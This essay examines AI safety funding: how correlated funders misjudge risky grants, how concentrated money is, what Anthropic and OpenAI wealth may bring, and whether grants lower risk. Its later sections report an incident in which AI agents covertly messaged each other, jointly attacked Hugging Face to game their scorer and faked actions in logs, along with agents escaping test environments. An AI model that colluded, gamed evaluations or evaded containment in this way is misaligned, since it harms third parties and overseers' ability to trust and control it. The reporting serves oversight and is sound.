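Sharing facts helps funders more than sharing conclusions. One funder may know that an applicant misused an earlier grant, or that an experiment has already failed elsewhere. Suppose sharing such facts cuts each of five funders' chance of backing a harmful project from 10% to 4%. The chance that at least one of them backs it then falls from 41% to 18% (1 − 0.96⁵), and each funder can still act alone. If the funders share only their ratings, they may copy the first rating.

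They could get some of both benefits by writing down their own judgements first, then exchanging facts and revising. But Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after a full discussion, and that sharing facts can be dangerous if the disagreement is about whether to release information.

A veto does less damage to good projects if funders can use it only to prevent harm. Suppose one of five funders wants to support a project, and each of the other four has a 60% chance of vetoing it if it is harmful and a 5% chance if it is good. If the four decide independently, a harmful project survives 3% of the time (0.4⁴) and a good one 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If they share a blind spot and always decide alike, a harmful project survives 40% of the time. The funders would also have to agree on what counts as harm, which is difficult when some groups want to halt AI development and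 others think a halt would be dangerous.

### What this means for each way of funding

At Coefficient Giving, an investigator recommends a typical grant and one other person approves it. If the two judged independently, each passing 10% of harmful projects and 50% of good ones as before, 1% of harmful projects and 25% of good ones would pass both. But the second person reads a recommendation written to persuade them, so the true figures are probably closer to those for a single judge. Full-time staff can learn more about a project than an NIH reviewer can, which is a good reason to use them for large or risky grants. The Norwegian results suggest that specialist knowledge alone won't make their choices consistent, so Coefficient could have a second investigator assess a sample of grants without seeing the first recommendation.

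Pooled funds often average their managers' scores. This reduces random error, but it can exclude a project that most of the managers strongly favour. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's former threshold of 2.9, a project with scores of 5, 5 and −2 would average 2.7 and fail, while one with three scores of 3 would pass. Rejecting the first project is sensible if the −2 reflects a danger that the other managers missed, but if it only reflects a lack of interest, the fund loses a promising project. A separate score for possible harm would let the fund distinguish these cases.

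In regranting, a project needs only one regrantor's support to get funded. If thirteen regrantors seriously considered a harmful project, each with an independent 10% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 75%. Small budgets limit how much money is wasted, but a small grant can still start something dangerous. Regranting is therefore best for projects whose worst likely outcome is that nothing happens, such as a student's first research project. For work that might make AI more capable, a regrantor should find out who else has turned it down and why.

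The shared rounds let evaluators disagree without having to compromise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom group gave far more to MIRI than the main group did, and a single panel's average would have hidden most of that difference. The groups had different aims, though, so their disagreement was not simply error. The curse also applies on Lightcone Commons, where one willing donor is enough to fund a project. Evaluators there could rate a random sample of applications before seeing the staff's star ratings, which would show how often the staff had steered them away from good applications.

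Direct donors are the most exposed to the curse, because they may not know who else has considered a project. If twenty donors each have the same 10% chance of a mistake, a harmful project gets funded 88% of the time. A donor can reduce the risk by calling a funder who turned the project down and asking why. If the reason was tax law or a limit on how much of a group's income one funder can provide, the donor may have found a real funding gap. If the reason was a specific danger, the donor needs an answer to it before giving.

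Funders who pay for results can examine finished work, but the curse still applies to investors who pay for that work in advance. An investor loses at most the money invested, even if the project does far more damage than that, so a risky project can look attractive to investors even when it is bad for everyone else. Funders could refuse to reward projects that were reckless at the start, even if they turned out well, but someone would then have to judge how risky each project had looked before it began.

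## Whether concentrated funding makes the field uniform or dependent

In the earlier example, five funders who shared every opinion chose the same projects as a single funder would. AI safety has about a dozen sizeable funders, but Coefficient Giving gives more than all the others combined. Critics worry that its grantees become too similar and depend on it too much. Its defenders reply that a large funder can build organisations that smaller funders cannot.

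### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 giving listed in Manifund's November bulletin and 54% of the giving projected there for 2026. The shares in the August edition were similar, at 72% and 56%. All these figures are rough because the bulletin double-counts some giving and includes estimates.

One way to measure concentration is to divide 1 by the sum of the funders' squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. On the November figures, that number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. But the increase depends on funders other than Coefficient carrying out their plans. If they gave only half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 70%, almost the same as in 2025.

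Some grantees depend on one funder far more than these shares suggest. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety organisations got roughly 80% of their budget from Good Ventures.

### How groups become similar

Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes how the field's policy groups came to resemble each other. A few early funders, mainly Open Philanthropy and for a time FTX, decided which organisations to start and shared an idea of what a good one looked like. Staff came through a few recruitment programmes, mostly from major universities in English-speaking countries. When an organisation did well, others copied it in new countries or areas of policy. Many groups now do some research, publicise it and brief policymakers, and they hold similar views on a wide range of issues.

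Outsiders therefore tend to treat these groups as one movement. Some of the groups campaigned for SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. Leicht writes that when the campaign backfired, most other safety organisations suffered too.

Suppose ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of a scandal or political defeat in a given year. If outsiders can tell the groups apart, an average of one group suffers each year. If one group's trouble always hurts the other nine, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that all ten suffer, for an average of 6.5.

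Shared funding only partly explains why the groups are alike. Founders from the same circles might have built similar groups even with money from ten different donors, and Leicht considers the original strategy sound for its time. He also points out that many groups can't find more funders, because only the usual ones are willing to pay. He suggests that groups specialise before seeking new donors. An openly conservative group, or one that works only on jobs, could approach donors who would never support a general AI safety organisation.

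### When grantees avoid disagreement

Grantees may keep quiet even if their funder never punishes critics. Suppose a group with a $2 million budget gets 80% of it from one funder, and thinks public criticism would carry a 5% risk of losing that money. The expected cost of speaking out is $80,000, and losing the money would probably force the group to close. If the funder supplied only 20%, the expected cost would be $20,000 and the group would probably survive the loss. The funder may then hear the least criticism from the people who know its work best, and mistake their silence for agreement.

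This kind of silence leaves little evidence, because nobody can count the articles that grantees decide not to write. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests, but her group has no Coefficient grant to lose. At least one grantee has been willing to criticise its funder. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, whose article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported Elmore's accusation and also questioned Coefficient's influence.

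### When a donor changes its mind

According to Todd, by January 2025 Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and MIRI. Each decision may have been reasonable, but it left several similar groups seeking new funding at once. Both MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, later received money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, so a smaller funder with different views can offset some of the loss.

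Suppose any donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. A group with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its money that year. A group with five equal donors who decide independently has a 41% chance of losing at least one, but less than a 1% chance of losing three or more. The group with five donors will face small cuts more often but will rarely have to close.

Those odds get worse if all five donors depend on the same source of wealth. After FTX collapsed, some of its grantees also faced demands to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that grantees would not face such demands over gifts from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. Such a collapse would still shrink future gifts.

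### What a large funder can do

Resolution started with a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. A commitment of that size lets founders plan for expensive computing power and hire experienced researchers who would hesitate to join a project with six months of funding. If there had been five funders, each might have waited for the others to commit, as Manifund's regrantors did with Apollo Research. A large funder can also follow a consistent strategy for years, paying first to train researchers and later for organisations that can employ them.

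Timaeus had several funders before it merged into Resolution. The merger gave its researchers far more money and made them more dependent on one funder.

FAR.AI draws on a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the organisation raised more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. Its principal supporters are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI expects this mix to help it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate.

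These five supporters are not entirely separate. Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and Tallinn was the only donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The announcement also doesn't show how much of the $30 million each supporter gave. If one gave $25 million, FAR.AI would still depend heavily on that supporter.

More funders also mean more paperwork. If applying and reporting to each funder takes 150 hours a year, having five funders instead of one takes an extra 600 hours, which costs $30,000 at $50 an hour. That is 0.1% of a $30 million budget but 15% of a $200,000 budget. A small new group may therefore do better to start with one funder and add others as it grows.

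A large funder can make its grantees less dependent without giving them less money. It can pay for several years in advance, or give a year's notice before it stops. It can also let people with different views direct some of its funding, as Tallinn does with his groups of evaluators.

### The money that could come from Anthropic

The new donors most likely to reduce Coefficient's share made their money in AI. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values its co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share. That is about three times the earlier estimate, which used Anthropic's February valuation.

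Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic contributes as many as three more for each share pledged. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The table uses the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | Who decides | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Each founder | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
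| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic | No timetable yet |

None of this money is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic's stock market filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients. Employees who use donor-advised funds could leave the money there for years, because these accounts have no annual payout requirement. The value of every pledge also follows the share price, which fell 8.5% on the second day of trading.

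The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to established nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses, and rules out lobbying and political giving. Advocacy groups that lobby would therefore need money from elsewhere. Anthropic's other recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the first payments going to a food bank, a shelter and similar groups. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports the Treasury Secretary's comments that at least one co-founder will give to a US government savings programme for children.

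Even a small part of this money could change AI safety funding. If 5% of the founders' and employees' total went to the field over ten years, it would provide about $940 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Adding that amount to the giving that Manifund lists for 2026 would reduce Coefficient's share to 36%, but Anthropic shares and the OpenAI Foundation would then together supply 43%.

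Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is Coefficient's main donor, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the two moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

More donors will not bring much variety if they all take the same advice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving asked other funders to correct its "blind spots", but they can't do that if they leave their decisions to Coefficient. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

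### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has said it will give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Manifund estimates that a quarter of this will go to AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the team responsible for that part. The team also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

Much of the OpenAI Foundation's giving is further from AI safety. In October it announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in the United States, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI products or none. That freedom prevents the foundation from using the grants to win customers for OpenAI, but the same freedom would not by itself prevent bias in choosing which safety groups to support.

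### Whether such money favours its source

A donor who holds AI company shares has a financial reason to avoid funding some kinds of work. If a new law cut Anthropic's share price by 10% from the offer price, the founders' pledges would be worth about $11 billion less. Even a founder who cared only about charity would therefore have a reason to oppose the law.

Donors may favour certain groups without thinking about the share price. Anthropic employees know their colleagues' research and the groups their friends run, and many joined the company because they agreed with its approach. Transformer expects the money to favour model evaluations, alignment research and governance plans that companies can accept. It expects PauseAI, MIRI and others that want much tighter limits on AI development to receive little. If that happens, founders of new groups will learn which plans attract money, and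 fewer will propose plans that don't.

The conflict is most direct for groups that check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for groups that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that expects more of these donations could lose them by criticising Anthropic, even if it owns no shares in the company.

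These donors' political gifts show that they are willing to support some regulation of their own industry. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians whom AI safety supporters were backing. The company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. But Public First Action backs two of the same four politicians, so the employees' gifts don't show whether the employees would fund a campaign that Anthropic opposed.

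Donors can weaken the conflict by selling their shares and investing elsewhere before they choose grantees. Founders would still have ties to the company after giving their shares away. A founder who keeps just 2% of their shares can still help decide how the founders cast their controlling vote (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

Grantees can also refuse funding. METR accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it usually applies stricter limits than that. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. As of March 2026, FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from staff at AI companies.

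If Anthropic employees pay for most alignment research, Coefficient and other donors can respond by moving their own money to auditors and advocates. The employees' donations would then help the whole field, including groups that can't accept them. This works only if other donors notice the change and are willing to fund those groups, and Good Ventures has avoided some of them in the past.

### Whether an intermediary can protect grantees

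OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project tests a different kind of protection, in which a company provides the money and someone else chooses what to fund. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million programme. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

The Institute ran the selection, screening short proposals and reviewing them against criteria set in advance. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* says that shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks working with a research sponsor on a full application. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's gift did not influence this process and only increased the number of approved projects that could be funded. Because OpenAI joined after the review was under way, applicants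 had little reason to write their proposals to please it.

Pooling also reduces how much money a project can lose if any one donor withdraws. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund. If it withdrew and every grant shrank equally, a £500,000 project would lose roughly £100,000, whereas the same project could lose the full £500,000 if OpenAI had funded it directly.

A donor can still influence a pool by attaching conditions. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, said Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research. That condition seems harmless, but a company could use a similar one to keep its money away from research it disliked. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned no such condition, but it also did not explain whether donors can see applications and rankings, or whether it could withdraw money the Institute had not yet spent.

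The protection also lasts only as long as the programme. The Institute at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It did not attribute the change to a donor, and it still plans other academic grants. But researchers whose grants run out may have to approach companies directly, without the Institute's protection.

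The AI Safety Fund lost some of its protection from company influence when its administrator closed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund in 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and it has a little over $10 million. The same companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described a separate organisation, Meridian, as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

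The Forum then announced new grantees that December, chosen from over 100 proposals in what it called a rigorous review. Its staff may choose fairly, but they work for a body that the donors founded, and one purpose of the fund is to support independent evaluations of advanced AI models. Applicants can't easily know whether a proposal that might embarrass a member company will get the same treatment as others. The Forum could reassure them by letting outside reviewers make the final decision and by keeping unsuccessful proposals from its members.

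An intermediary is harder to influence if it has its own money. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $5 million each to a Simons Foundation programme that helps mathematicians adapt to AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*. The foundation manages and awards the money. It has supported mathematics for decades, so it could withstand the loss of either donor much more easily than a fund financed by companies could.

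Payment in advance also helps. A company that pays an intermediary $10 million a year for five years can withhold the last $30 million if a grantee publishes something unwelcome in the second year. It can't do that if it pays the full $50 million at the start. An intermediary that receives shares should sell them quickly, because otherwise its budget will depend on the success of a company its grantees are supposed to examine.

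## Whether a larger AI safety field lowers the risk

Even an auditor that is completely independent of AI companies makes people safer only if its findings are right, a company or government acts on them, and that action lowers the risk. Every intermediary depends on these steps, but none controls them. Nobody has measured how much the risk falls when the field grows. The best evidence comes from cases where a donation can be traced to a piece of work, and the work to a decision.

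### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. Many found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings. About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program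 worked. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked actions, so even a company's own logs can mislead it.

Donations funded both METR and Redwood. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would use the money to test whether AI systems can act on their own and to help companies and governments run such tests. METR also lists Longview's pooled funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations among its funding sources. Redwood had received more than $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by mid-2022. Coefficient Giving announced its grants of more than $70 million to Redwood after the investigation, so those grants probably paid for little of it.

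Because of the earlier funding, experienced people were available when OpenAI needed them. They agreed terms on 29 July and started work that evening. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 in computing credits.

### What the investigation changed

The investigation gave the public a fuller account of the attack. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, while the outside report quoted it at length. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed its analysis.

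OpenAI's precautions are harder to credit to the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, because OpenAI might have taken the same steps without them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. The outside report came out eight days later, although OpenAI had already seen earlier versions. OpenAI was also worried about a new model's hacking abilities, and its own staff and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating the attack.

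The underlying danger remained. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could not guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Wijk and colleagues could not say whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, because the agreed terms excluded that question. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say that, apart from what they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing tight restrictions and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

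OpenAI has also let outsiders review its internal monitoring. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, which overlapped with the investigation, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

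### When companies adopt a safety method

METR also developed an early version of a method in which a company decides in advance which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards, tests for them, and adds the safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. According to METR, many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. METR says independent funding is crucial to its choice of research, but does not say which grant paid for this work.

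Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of these policies, and it has given outsiders a standard to judge the company by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. After reading it, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against the policy.

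METR's finding gave the public information it could not have got from released models, but METR can't make Anthropic slow down. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. Without a duty to investigate and fix such problems, more funding for evaluators could produce more warnings but few changes.

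### Where outside money adds the most

Donors are more likely to make a difference where companies have little reason to do the safety work themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on using human feedback to train models and 24% were on interpretability. None was mainly about risks from several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that may be working against its developer.

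Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack. Redwood had pioneered research on controlling untrustworthy models, so donors had paid for work that companies published little about. That research did not prevent the attack, but it helped Redwood develop the expertise to investigate one.

Donors' contribution to interpretability is less clear. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant argued that interpretability tools can already identify some misaligned behaviour. Another apparently doubted that the safety community had made interpretability research start earlier or grow faster. If companies would have done the research anyway, its success is little evidence of the grants' value.

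### Safety work that speeds up AI

A successful safety method can also make AI more profitable. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. It trains a model to give answers people prefer. Delaney and colleagues note that it also made models more helpful. It reduces offensive answers too, so companies had both safety and commercial reasons to adopt it.

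Suppose the field does 100 units of useful research a year, and the decisions that settle whether advanced AI is safe are five years away. If extra funding raises output to 120 units a year, the field will produce 600 units by then instead of 500. But if side effects of the work bring those decisions forward by ten months, the field has only four years and two months, in which it produces 500 units, and the gain disappears. If the decisions come forward by less than ten months, the field still produces more than it would have without the funding.

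Evaluations can create the same problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its research speed that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says that publishing the causes could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets and make METR's conclusions harder to check.

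Training programmes can speed up AI development if their graduates join companies to make models more capable. Suppose 80 of 100 graduates work on safety, roughly the share MATS reports, and the other 20 all work on capabilities. The programme does net harm only if the capabilities researchers each do, on average, more than four times as much harm as the safety researchers each do good. The threshold is still four if half of each group would have taken the same jobs anyway. But a few exceptional researchers could do much more harm than average, and the share of graduates working on safety would not show this.

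### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

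In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy got the seat mainly in exchange for its endorsement. By his count, its grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. If he was right about the endorsement, the grant could have reassured people about OpenAI before anyone knew whether the board seat would make OpenAI safer.

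People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Such ties can help a funder understand an organisation, but they also make impartial judgement harder.

A defender of the grant wrote in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a board member's influence is hard to prove. The defender also rejected the idea that OpenAI might never have existed without Open Philanthropy. An anonymous commenter replied that few critics held that view, and that most were comparing what happened with a world in which OpenAI had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors. Someone in the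 discussion recalled that Altman had seemed happy for Open Philanthropy to join but had not needed the deal.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become extremely important, which raised both the value of any influence over safety and the harm from any misplaced endorsement. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, where Karnofsky led the latest revision of the safety policy. Testing whether the grant worked would require evidence that OpenAI made decisions differently because Karnofsky was on its board. Open Philanthropy planned to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but public debate about the grant has not settled whether it did.

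### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

Lightcone Infrastructure ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety and related causes from August 2021 to March 2023. It cost about $110,000 a month, plus staff time, and an estimated 500 to 600 people used it. Lightcone's main funders were Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, the FTX Future Fund, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*.

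In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) explained that the office's value depended on whether the surrounding movement was doing good, since an office that helped everyone in a harmful movement would increase the harm. Habryka had come to doubt that the movement was doing good, especially after FTX collapsed.

He thought that people worried about AI had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought that talking about the dangers of powerful AI had made many people keener to build it. Much safety research looked to him suspiciously similar to ordinary research to make AI more capable. He guessed that work on human feedback had attracted a lot of investment by helping companies turn their models into products.

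Habryka also worried that a training method could make today's models look safe but fail on stronger ones, so people might relax too early. He believed that many alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the subject look respectable. Pace added that many newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job more than they wanted to solve the problem.

Several commenters on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* disagreed. One guessed that only 10% to 20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look respectable. A DeepMind researcher said he deliberately did some of this work and thought it was useful, but that his colleagues also did a lot of direct research. A MATS participant said the office had more than tripled how fast they learned.

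Commenters also disagreed about how much the wider movement had sped up AI. One put the expected speed-up at about five years, while another put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten years at perhaps 3%. These are guesses, but even the possibility of a five-year speed-up is a serious objection to growing the field without considering what new people will do.

Closing the office may not have slowed that growth much. One commenter believed that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office from Lightcone's funders within weeks. If so, the closure mainly freed Lightcone's staff for other projects.

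Lightcone later opened its conference venue, Lighthaven. In the comments, the team said it still believed in shared spaces but regretted supporting the movement as it was in 2023. Habryka now also runs Lightcone Commons, where funders choose which projects to support. His later work is consistent with his original complaint about growing the field indiscriminately.

### If the decisive period comes soon

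Useful work can arrive too late to affect the most important decisions about advanced AI. Suppose people who start training today become productive in two years. Each trainee contributes one year of work before those decisions if they come in three years, and eight years of work if they come in ten.

In an invented example, a donor could spend $1 million on a training programme, hiring for an existing team, or computing power. The training programme brings in ten new researchers, who after two years add a total of $1 million a year in value beyond their costs. The existing team takes six months to hire, then produces work worth $1.5 million over the next year. The extra computing power lets researchers produce work worth $1.2 million in the first six months.

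| Decisive period starts in | Training | Existing team | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0 | $0 | $1.2M |
| 1 year | $0 | $0.75M | $1.2M |
| 2 years | $0 | $1.5M | $1.2M |
| 3 years | $1M | $1.5M | $1.2M |
| 5 years | $3M | $1.5M | $1.2M |
| 10 years | $8M | $1.5M | $1.2M |

Training becomes worth more than the existing team after three and a half years. But a donor who expects the decisive period in two years may still prefer training if there is a reasonable chance that the period will come later. If there is an 80% chance that it comes in two years and a 20% chance that it comes in ten, training is worth 0.2 × $8 million = $1.6 million on average, slightly more than the existing team.

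The two-year delay is also an assumption. An experienced engineer or mathematician might need only six months. In that case, training would match the existing team if the decisive period came in two years. A programme for career changers may therefore be better than one for undergraduates when time is short.

Recent evidence about timing is mixed. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away, though he lists several ways it could be wrong.

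In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy tests. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI handles much shorter tasks in everyday work and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. If he is right, there may be more time for training to have an effect.

Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work across different timelines. The larger computing budgets and salaries that Coefficient Giving encourages should produce results sooner than new training programmes. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, gives a reason to fund existing teams. She writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs excellent new researchers and that its fundraising limits how well it can compete with AI companies' rising pay.

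However, existing teams can use only so much money productively. If a team hires so quickly that its senior staff spend all their time on management, its next million dollars may produce much less than its first. Extra computing power also does little for a team without good experiments to run.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make training and hiring people less urgent. Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and rarely left it to make discoveries on its own.

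AI may not speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI doubles the speed of work with clear right answers but helps less with deciding what to test, capabilities could pull further ahead of safety.

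The Hugging Face investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts, so they too relied on an AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise them. It made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' account of events. About 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

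Suppose a safety project needs 60 days of analysis and 40 days of human judgement. If AI does the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100. Doubling the computing budget might halve the remaining analysis time, saving three more days. A second experienced researcher who halves the judgement time would save 20. In this example, AI makes experienced people more valuable, and a new trainee helps only after learning to make those judgements.

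Computing power can be the main obstacle even when a project has enough skilled people. The Hugging Face investigators used about $67,000 of credits a day, all from OpenAI, the company they were examining. If a donor paid for the credits instead, the investigators would have one less tie to OpenAI, but they would still need its permission to see the evidence.

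## How an intermediary's theory of change can be tested

An intermediary can plan a test of its theory of change before it makes its first grant. It has to write down what it expects at each step between the money and lower risk, how someone will check, and which result would prove the expectation wrong. The Hugging Face investigation let outsiders follow donors' money as far as a decision at an AI company, but nobody had planned it as a test of the donors or their advisers.

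### A test plan for an invented fund

A hypothetical fund opens in January 2027 with $10 million a year from three donors. Its staff choose 50 technical safety projects from 300 applications and give them an average of $200,000 each. Running the fund costs another $500,000. The plan below covers the first year's grants.

| Link | Claim that could prove false | Indicator | Threshold | Date | If the fund misses it |
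|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The fund is cheap to run and to apply to | Running costs plus applicants' time | At most 8% of grants | January 2028 | Shorten the form or cut running costs |
| Choice | Staff choose better projects than the donors would | Outside specialists compare 30 pairs of applications | They prefer the staff's choice in at least 20 | March 2028 | Repeat next year, and close after a second miss |
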